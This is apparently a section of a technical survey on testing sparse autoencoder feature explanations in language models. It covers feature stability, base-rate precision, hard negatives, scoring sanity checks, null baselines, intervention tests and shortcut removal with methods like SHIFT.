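The features can change as well as the examples, because SAE training starts from random weights and a run with another seed produces a different set of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature there. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%.

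Stable and unstable features get quite different explanations. Stable features often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while unstable ones more often respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Among explanations with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

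Stable features also had higher detection scores, and were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect score. Scores just below perfect are hard to interpret because, by the paper's description, 12 of the 14 test excerpts per feature came from activating text, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 86% of the time. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the gap, because unstable features still fired on average about 3,600 times in 2 million tokens (0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features).

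A high detection score doesn't show that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, some features still got high detection scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

As a group, unstable features cover nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Each SAE divides that region up differently. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reproduce every point in the plane, but each feature is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 concepts lay in one plane. Features for those 20 reappeared in about a quarter of the runs, and features for the other 80 in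 nearly all. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

An explanation of an unstable feature may still be accurate for that feature, but it doesn't support the claim that the model treats the pattern as a unit, since another SAE would have divided the same activations differently. Removing unstable features also did less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

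More training data helps up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched one in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Explanation scores did not rise in the same way, and in several settings they were higher for the SAEs trained on less data. A researcher who chose an SAE by its explanation scores could therefore easily pick one whose features hardly ever reappear.

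### Agreement between explainers

An easier way to repeat an explanation is to give the same feature to several explainers. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people code the same material independently and agreement between them suggests that a reading is reliable.

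The tool splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A phrase's weight counts in full if all three explainers contributed to its group, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the counted weights divided by three. If each explainer gives two phrases, one about missing things and one that matches no other phrase, the score is (3 × 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

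Low consensus suggests that a person should look at the feature. The examples may have no common pattern, or one explainer may have noticed something the others missed. In this case the explainers also worked from differently chosen examples, so they may disagree because of the examples rather than the models.

High consensus is weaker evidence because, as *DECODE* warns, the explainers may share the same biases. They may also be missing the same evidence. For example, three explainers that see only activating examples of the "don't stop" feature could all answer "stop".

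## Which tests can show that an explanation is wrong?

Explainers that share a mistake will agree on it, so researchers need to test the explanation on inputs where it could fail. Whether a wrong explanation fails a test depends largely on which inputs researchers choose and how they score the results.

### Held-out examples

The excerpts an explainer has seen can't test its explanation, because the explanation was written to fit them. A list of the forty excerpts would fit all forty and predict nothing else. Researchers therefore hold some excerpts back for testing. Splitting by document is safer than splitting by excerpt. If one excerpt from an article about a politician is shown to the explainer and another is held back, an explanation that wrongly names the politician can still pass.

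Scores on held-out excerpts also tend to be too high if researchers used the same excerpts to choose the explanation. Suppose an explainer writes 20 versions of a description, each with a true detection score of 0.74, and a researcher keeps the version that scores best on 200 held-out excerpts. The standard error of each score is about 0.03, so the best version will score about 0.80 if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if all versions are scored on the same excerpts. Methods that revise their explanations repeatedly can have this problem, including the tree-based explainer proposed in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025). To score the final version fairly, researchers need excerpts that were not used to write or choose it.

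New excerpts that activate the feature still test only the explanation's recall. Testing its precision requires excerpts on which the feature is zero, and the usual way of choosing those is weak.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a feature fires on 0.01% of texts. Its explanation picks out 90% of the activating texts and 2% of the others.

| | Balanced test | Corpus of a million texts |
|---|---|---|
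| Activating texts picked out | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other texts picked out | 2 of 100 | 19,998 of 999,900 |
| Precision | 98% | 0.45% |

The explanation and its error rates are the same in both columns. Only the mix of texts differs. If π is the share of texts that activate the feature, r the recall, and f the share of non-activating texts that the explanation wrongly picks out, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

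A balanced test sets π, the share of texts that activate the feature, to 0.5, but in this corpus it is 0.0001. That is realistic for SAE features, since Paulo and colleagues put the activating share of the relevant contexts below 0.01%. The explanation would have an excellent detection score of 0.94, but predicting that the feature will fire whenever a text fits the explanation would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

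Adding random non-activating texts helps only slowly. If the explanation wrongly picks out none of 100, the false-alarm rate f could still be as high as 3% (the 95% bound), and precision as low as 0.3%. To show that precision is at least one half, f has to be below 0.009%, which takes about 33,000 random texts with no false alarms. The scorer would also have to make fewer than one mistake in 11,000 judgements, so a false alarm may be more likely to come from a scorer's mistake than from a flaw in the explanation.

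A much quicker test is to start from texts that fit the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. In the example, there is a 96% chance that none of the first ten would, so the problem would be obvious almost at once. Finding such texts is expensive, though. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, having a language model judge a million excerpts for one feature costs about $59. That is reasonable for a feature someone plans to rely on, but too expensive to repeat for a million features.

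### Hard negatives

It takes less work to look for non-activating texts where the explanation is likely to be wrong. These texts, called hard negatives, resemble the activating examples. As in the "don't stop" example, random texts can't replace them because they rarely contain the relevant word.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi look for hard negatives, which are sentences similar to the activating ones that don't activate the feature. They report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and that hard negatives expose biases in existing methods. Which hard negatives are found depends on how similarity is measured. For a cooking feature, a measure that mostly tracks topic will find other sentences about cooking, but it may miss a sentence that uses the same word in a different sense.

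The SAE can also supply hard negatives. Two features with similar decoder directions add nearly the same thing to the SAE's output, so they often fire in related contexts. Texts where only one of them fires are good tests of whether an explanation can tell the two apart. Paulo and colleagues suggested this method, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used it in the harder version of its test. The table gives the average AUROC against random and hard negatives for 100 randomly chosen features per model. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small judged the excerpts in the first pair of columns, and they swapped roles in the second.

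| Model | Random (Qwen explains) | Hard (Qwen explains) | Random (Mistral explains) | Hard (Mistral explains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
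| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

With hard negatives, the average score fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen wrote the explanations and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral did. Chance is 0.5, so hard negatives removed 30% to 40% of the margin above chance.

They can also change a comparison. Against random negatives, features of Gemma-2-9B look clearly better explained than those of GPT-2. Against hard negatives, the two are level. (This doesn't prove that they are equally well explained. The Gemma SAE has almost five times as many features, so a feature's nearest neighbour may be closer and the test harder.)

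The paper's fix for SAEs is another example. Before training the SAE, it removes the one direction that dominates the activations. In the five models where this helped under both explainers, explanations of the most important features improved against random negatives by an average of 0.20 with Qwen as the explainer and 0.08 with Mistral. Against hard negatives, the gains were 0.14 and 0.02, and those with Mistral disappeared in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B.

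An explanation can also fail on a hard negative because of how the feature behaves. For example, a "starts with S" feature may stay off on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed that case. This method would then count "short" as a hard negative. The explanation wrongly predicts that the feature will activate on "short", but no sensible rewording would fix the error.

Adding hard negatives doesn't solve the base-rate problem either. Suppose texts similar to the activating ones make up 0.1% of the corpus in the earlier example, and the explanation wrongly picks out 30% of them but makes no other false positives. Precision would be 75% on a test set of 100 activating texts and 100 hard negatives, but about 23% in the corpus. Hard negatives are good for finding errors, but researchers need to know how common such texts are to estimate precision in the corpus.

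### Writing counterexamples

Researchers can also write their own test texts. EleutherAI suggested editing text that activates the feature, for instance by replacing the key word with a synonym that doesn't activate it. If the explanation describes the word's meaning but the feature activates on only one spelling, the edited text shows the error.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses written counterexamples to challenge a much broader claim, that certain features detect reasoning. When a few of the tokens associated with a feature were inserted into text that contains no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features fired, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model tried to write texts without reasoning that activate the feature, which would show that "reasoning" has poor recall as an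 explanation. It also tried to paraphrase reasoning texts so that the feature turns off, which would show that the explanation has poor precision.

Another test is to write texts from the explanation alone and check whether they activate the feature. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test instead uses texts that imitate the activating examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better explanations, gives two examples. Neuronpedia described one feature as firing on web development instructions and another as firing on third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit these descriptions did not activate the features. The second feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts with such titles activated it more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia.

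The texts that failed to activate the feature are good evidence against the old labels, but those that succeeded are weaker evidence for the new one, because they show only that some inputs fitting the label activate the feature. A feature that fires on "Hates" in film titles and also on "Loves" would pass the same test. Oikarinen and colleagues note that generated inputs in general have this limit, since a prompt produces examples of the named concept but can't reveal what else the feature responds to.

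### Which scores notice the error?

Even when the test data contain the errors, the score may hardly change. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for this. They begin with labels that mark which inputs contain the correct concept for a neuron, and damage them in two ways:

- Missing labels: remove a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
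- Extra labels: add positive labels to random other inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

A usable score should fall in both cases. A drop of more than 0.001 counts as noticeable, and a score passes if it drops by that much for more than 90% of neurons.

In this example, a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the explanation picks out exactly those ten, so all the measures below start at 1. The middle columns show their values after the damage, and the last two show how often each measure detected the damage in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments on vision and language models.

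| Measure | Half removed | Number doubled | Noticed removal | Noticed addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 99% | 54% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

Recall can't fall when an explanation picks out more inputs. Precision behaves differently on real neurons than in the toy example because real explanations aren't perfect. Removing a random half of a real explanation's labels leaves its precision the same on average, so precision falls by chance about half the time.

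Accuracy and balanced accuracy fail because most inputs neither activate the feature nor contain the concept. The ten extra labels are half of the explanation's positive labels, but they affect only 0.1% of the 9,990 inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on active and inactive inputs, so it falls by only 0.0005. AUROC has the same weakness and detected the extra labels for 59% of neurons. Detection scores are usually balanced accuracies or AUROCs, so a high score is poor evidence that an explanation isn't too broad.

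Only five of 18 measures passed: the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (also called the Jaccard index).

Switching to one of these measures doesn't help if the sample is still balanced. In the toy example, a test with the ten activating inputs and ten random others has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten wrongly labelled ones. In the other 99% of tests, the F1 score would be 1. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same effect with correlation. They could use it to detect extra labels for nearly every neuron when they tested on all inputs, but for only 60% when they tested on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Most simulation scores use this sampling scheme.

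Real mistakes tend to involve related concepts, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", and got essentially the same results. They also tested how consistently each measure ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, using neurons with a known concept, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 on all inputs and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Recall scored 0.67.

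Precision fails the missing-labels check but still scored 0.80 on that test, almost as high as F1 (0.81), perhaps because few of the wrong candidates were narrower versions of the right one. Passing the two checks is also only a minimum requirement, because a measure that responds to the right errors can still be too noisy to use on ten excerpts.

### Measuring precision directly

The base-rate problem is easiest to solve when a program can decide which texts fit an explanation. The wildcard patterns that Gao and colleagues tried are explanations of this kind. Each is a set of n-grams, or short sequences of tokens, in which a wildcard matches any token. The method, adapted from an earlier one called Neuron to Graph, builds them as follows:

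1. Take up to 16 random activating texts.
2. Cut each one from the left to find the shortest ending that still activates the feature.
3. Replace each remaining token with padding. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Use another 16 activating texts to measure recall.

For the "don't stop" feature, step 2 should keep "don't" because the feature turns off without it. The method tests variations of the text on the model, which can show that a word is necessary, while an explainer that only reads activating examples has to guess whether it is.

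Checking whether a text matches an n-gram pattern takes very little compute, so researchers can search a whole corpus and measure what share of the matches activate the feature. That share is the precision at the real base rate, and measuring it requires no balanced sample and no scorer that might make mistakes. But n-grams can't express most concepts. A feature for sarcasm would get a long list of phrases with low recall, even if "sarcasm" described it perfectly. Gao and colleagues found that these patterns work best for SAEs that have many features but few active at a time.

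For explanations in ordinary language, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a set of separate measures in *FADE*. Three of them compare a description with activations:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the description. The score is high if they activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates ordinary texts for whether they contain the concept. The score is high if the texts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than the rest.
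- Purity: the score is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on texts with the concept.

(A fourth, faithfulness, involves changing the feature's value and observing the model's output.)

Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on recipes and laboratory protocols, but its description is just "recipes". Recipes written by a language model activate the feature, so clarity is high. Real recipes activate it more strongly than almost all other texts, so responsiveness is also high. But if recipes and protocols are equally common, purity is only about 0.5. The low purity shows that the description leaves out half of what the feature responds to, which a single combined score would have hidden.

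Low clarity is harder to interpret because it can result from a bad description or an unreliable feature. If the feature fires on only a random fifth of recipes, both clarity and responsiveness drop to about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance, but "recipes" may still be the best available description. Comparing the result with a sensitivity test that leaves out the description would help to distinguish the two causes.

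### Null baselines

Researchers also need to know what a worthless explanation would score. As baselines, Paulo and colleagues scored explanations randomly assigned to features and explanations generated for the features of a random-weight SAE attached to a trained model.

| | Median detection score | Middle half | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.51 |
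| Randomly initialised SAE | 0.54 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.55 |
| Trained SAE | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.76 |

The trained SAE does much better than either baseline, so its explanations carry information about its features. The evidence is weaker for an individual feature. A quarter of the randomly assigned explanations scored at least 0.58, and a quarter of the real ones scored at most 0.63, so a score of 0.6 is weak evidence that an explanation fits its feature.

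Random assignment is also a weak baseline. For any sport feature, even a vague description such as "words related to sport" would beat a randomly assigned explanation. A stricter baseline would give each feature the explanation of its nearest neighbour in the SAE. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that many explanations don't distinguish between very similar features, so many would probably fail to beat this baseline.

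*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the table. The study compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models of different sizes with SAEs trained on random versions of the same models. Some versions had new random weights throughout, some kept the original token embeddings (the input vectors that represent each token), and some were the models before any training. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features and scored the explanations by fuzzing. Scores for the trained and random versions were similar in the larger models, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

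Paulo and colleagues' baseline applies a random SAE to a trained model, so the SAE's features are arbitrary directions, not fitted to the model's activations. Heap and colleagues instead trained an SAE on the activations of a random model. Even a random model gives each occurrence of a token the same starting vector, and traces of that vector remain through the layers. An SAE can learn to detect these traces, and its features then respond to particular tokens, which makes the features easy to explain.

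A control supports this account. Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector every time. Scores fell to about chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ,

where pᵥ is token v's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

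The high scores in random models therefore don't mean that the explanations are wrong. "The word 'river'" may be a perfectly accurate description of a feature in a random model. The result shows that an accurate explanation is no evidence that the model *learned* anything. The three baselines answer different questions:

| What is random | What a clear gap from the real score indicates |
|---|---|
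| The assignment of explanations | The score depends on the explanation |
| The SAE | The SAE's training made its features easier to explain |
| The model | The model's training made its features easier to explain |

A test can also have flaws that none of these baselines is designed to find. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined whether the way a program builds test items gives away the answers. In fuzzing, the number of marked tokens could do so. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of a GPT-2 SAE. In activating excerpts, the program had marked only the stronger activations, an average of 1.9 tokens. In non-activating excerpts, it had marked a number of tokens that was fixed for each run and averaged 3.6. A rule that was given the fixed number and counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without seeing the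 explanation or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read both.

The counting rule's success doesn't show that the language models relied on the same cues. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the number and position of the marks no longer revealed the answer, the rule's score fell to 0.499, as expected, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. In Paulo and colleagues' baseline, randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51 on fuzzing, and they would have scored much higher if the scorer had relied on such cues. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs were wrong.

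Other test sets have similar flaws. OpenAI computes its simulation scores on a mix of strongly activating and random texts, so a predictor can score well just by telling the two kinds apart. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, predicting each text's true average activation for all of its tokens gave a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. The comparison isn't fair, because the first predictor uses the true averages, but it shows how well a method could score without identifying which tokens in a text activate the neuron.

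Chen recommends reporting an explanation's score alongside the best score that any rule can reach without reading the explanation. The real explanation should beat that baseline, and a shuffled one should not. Jev, a commercial model, passed the shuffled-explanation check on newly built items without the position cues, with an average correlation of 0.33 for real explanations and 0.01 for shuffled ones. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, repeating the fuzzing test for one feature with a shuffled explanation costs less than a cent.

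## What should be checked before acting on a feature?

Detection and fuzzing scores measure how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires. Someone who wants to use the feature may need to know something else, depending on what they plan to do:

| Action | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Using the feature as a detector | It fires on most of the inputs that matter and on few others |
| Steering with it (raising its value to change the output) | Raising it pushes the output towards the concept without garbling the text |
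| Removing it (setting its value to zero) | An unwanted behaviour depends on it, and little else does |
| Reporting it as a finding about the model | The description holds beyond the sample; if the claim is that the model *uses* the concept, changing the feature also changes the output |

### Wrong descriptions and bad cues

Researchers use "spurious" for two different problems. The first is a spurious explanation, which describes a feature incorrectly. The second is a model's reliance on a shortcut feature, which tracks a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in training. This reliance is a problem even if the feature's description is correct.

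Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into professors and nurses, and a feature labelled "female pronouns" pushes it towards "nurse". The label may be wrong, perhaps because the feature responds to hospital words and the explainer's ten examples all happened to be about women. In that case, someone should rewrite the label and leave the model alone, because removing the feature would take away legitimate evidence. If the label is right, someone should change the model instead.

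Rejecting a correct label because pronouns have nothing to do with the job leaves the bias in place, and trusting a wrong label damages a working classifier. A researcher can't judge a label by how sensible it sounds, since "source tag" was an absurd but correct explanation of how a classifier recognised horses. Telling a correct label from a wrong one takes two experiments. The first is to swap the pronouns in biographies with and without hospital words, to see whether the feature changes with the pronouns or with the hospital words. The second is to change the feature's value and see whether the classifier's answer changes. The feature is a gender shortcut only if it changes with the pronouns and changing it alters the classifier's answer.

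### How an intervention test works

The second experiment is an intervention test. It has five steps:

1. Write down which output should change, in which direction, and on which inputs.
2. Collect fresh inputs, including some on which nothing should change.
3. Run the model on each input twice, once normally and once with the feature set to zero (ablation) or raised (amplification).
4. Measure the change in the predicted output and in unrelated outputs.
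5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random features that fire about as often, using interventions of the same size.

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never matches the activations x exactly, so researchers usually add the error, x − x̂, back after changing a feature. Ablating feature i then only subtracts aᵢ(x)vᵢ from x, where aᵢ(x) is the feature's activation and vᵢ is its decoder direction. The size of the intervention is the length of that vector.

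In an ablation test, the control features should be active on the same inputs as the feature being tested. Matching them on overall firing rate is not enough, because a random SAE feature is already zero on almost every input, so setting it to zero changes nothing and almost any active feature would look important by comparison. Alternatively, the test can write the same value into the tested feature and the controls, as *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does for a physics model. It copies a feature's activation from one class of particle events into another, and gives the same activation to control features with matching firing rates. It calls a feature causal only if the effect is large enough, exceeds the effects of the controls, and is specific to the concept.

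The number of control features matters more than the number of outputs. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering with a chosen set of three features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Five unrelated sets of three, matched on the length of their combined direction, produced none in 360. If all 432 outputs were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about three times in a million. But four of the seven came from one recipe prompt, and there were only five control sets. If all six sets were equally likely to produce the most placeholder text, the chosen set would do so one time in six. With 19 control sets, that chance would fall to one in 20.

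Interventions of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. The control sets made between 8% and 54% of outputs degenerate, compared with 4% for the chosen set. A fairer comparison matches interventions by how much they shift the model's next-token probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

### From predicting activations to predicting effects

Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on OpenAI's neuron explanations in 2023. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and set some neurons to the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen on the basis of their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Explanations about numbers were the only exception.

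Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects. This comparison favours choosing by activation, because Huang and colleagues measured the activations on the test inputs. Still, it shows that causally relevant neurons existed and that the explanations failed to identify them. Even in the first layer, it took the best 20% of neurons to account for 80% of the effect, and Huang and colleagues found no neuron in any task that could change the answer by itself.

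Paulo and colleagues cite this result as a reason for scoring interventions on SAE features directly. For each feature, they took 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. They raised the feature until the KL divergence reached a chosen value, then let the model write up to eight more tokens. An explainer described the effect from the tokens whose probability had risen most on ten of the prompts. A scorer then judged that description z on text from the other thirty:

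S = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | text without it)]

If the description is "reputation" and S is 2, the scorer assigns that word a probability about 7.4 (e²) times as high given the altered text as given the original text. The KL divergence has to be held fixed because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, and that repetition is easy to describe.

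In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features of a randomly initialised SAE, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a low fuzzing score is a poor reason to discard a feature. But each feature had two different descriptions, one for each score, so the correlation doesn't show how well a description based on inputs predicts the feature's effect.

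*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing descriptions based on activating examples with two kinds based on output. The first kind is based on the tokens that score highest and lowest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The second is based on the tokens whose scores change most when the feature's activation is raised on 32 random prompts.

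To test a description, they let the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified the feature, then did the same with two random features at matched KL divergence. A judge model read the three sets of texts and picked the one it thought best fit the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from activating examples, and 57% and 55% with the two output-based kinds. If the judge guessed whenever it couldn't tell, descriptions from activating examples identified the effect for only about 24% of features, and those from the best output-based method did so for about 35%.

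Descriptions from activating examples were better at predicting activations, and combining both kinds worked best overall. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so it probably helps the model write "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither half of the description would show that by itself. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds by hand for 100 features, the descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. They included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

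Output-based descriptions also help when a feature has no activating examples. In a sample of residual-stream features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, prompts built from these descriptions activated 62%. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so these features can fire but may rarely do so in ordinary text.

Choosing an SAE for its explanation scores helps only a little with steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering performance. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation fell to about zero once the study selected the features best suited to steering.

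A feature can be useless as a detector but excellent for steering. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features that matched a concept by correlation had no causal effect in a degraded SAE, and 9% in an excellent one. Part of the cause is that some pairs of concepts point in opposite directions, d and −d. A feature along d can't go below zero, so it stays off when the second concept is present, but steering the model along −d still produces that concept. Successful steering is therefore not evidence that a monitor would work.

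### Removing a shortcut

The best-known case of acting on explained features is SHIFT, a method from Marks, Rager and colleagues' *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a linear classifier on activations from the small model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession.

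Marks and colleagues first found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, they inspected the examples that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task, many of them related to gender, and set all 55 to zero. The table shows the results, in percent, on biographies in which gender and profession were independent. The gender column measures how well the classifier's answer predicts gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the profession accuracy for whichever group had the lowest, such as male nurses.

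| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues measured the outcome directly, so this is strong evidence that removing the features worked, but weaker evidence that each label was right. They call their judgements highly informative because the result matched that of using the balanced data to find and remove the 55 features most responsible for gender accuracy. But any two sets of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, so the two results might be similar even if many individual judgements were poor. Their baselines don't include removing 55 of the 67 at random, which would have been a useful control.

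*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models, using a method that takes less compute to find the features. Profession accuracy was comparable to SHIFT's, and the gender measure stayed near 50%.

Removing a concept is harder than steering, because it requires finding every feature that carries the concept, whereas amplifying one feature may be enough to change the output. *SAEBench* turned SHIFT into an automatic test of removal. The test trains a biased classifier, sets the features most associated with the unwanted cue to zero, and measures how much accuracy on the intended label improves. When the number of removed features was fixed, most SAE designs did worse as they grew wider, possibly because a wide SAE splits a concept among more features.

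*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited this test, which Chanin had helped to create, and found it unreliable. With ten features removed, the scores of two of the four SAEs fell as training went on, which would mean that training made them worse. On artificial data with known concepts, scores with many features removed were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Scores also varied with the random seed. With 500 features removed, one SAE averaged 0.351, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.086 for a single run of each to tell them apart. Chanin advises against using the test to evaluate SAEs. A good benchmark score therefore can't replace measuring the outcome of a particular removal, though this doesn't undermine the SHIFT result.

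### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT to work without knowing the shortcut in advance, but they had built the gender bias into the data. Finding an unsuspected cue may be much harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this with image classifiers and older kinds of explanation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the classifier assign more than 85% of them to that class. They counted a classifier as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

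Heatmaps of important pixels could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but not the blur. They could also wrongly suggest that a classifier relied on a feature. On hand X-rays with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared one type of heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it (1 means identical). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the classifier with the tag removed, but not proof that the classifier uses it.

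They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
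| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut classifier. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so the scores can't reveal a cue that nobody has named.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations carry information about unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some explanations may. Both results could be right, since a statistical comparison can detect traces of a shortcut that a person overlooks. SAE features have an advantage here because nobody has to name the concepts before the search. A convincing test would give the features to people who don't know which cue the researchers planted.

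### Is a simpler detector better?

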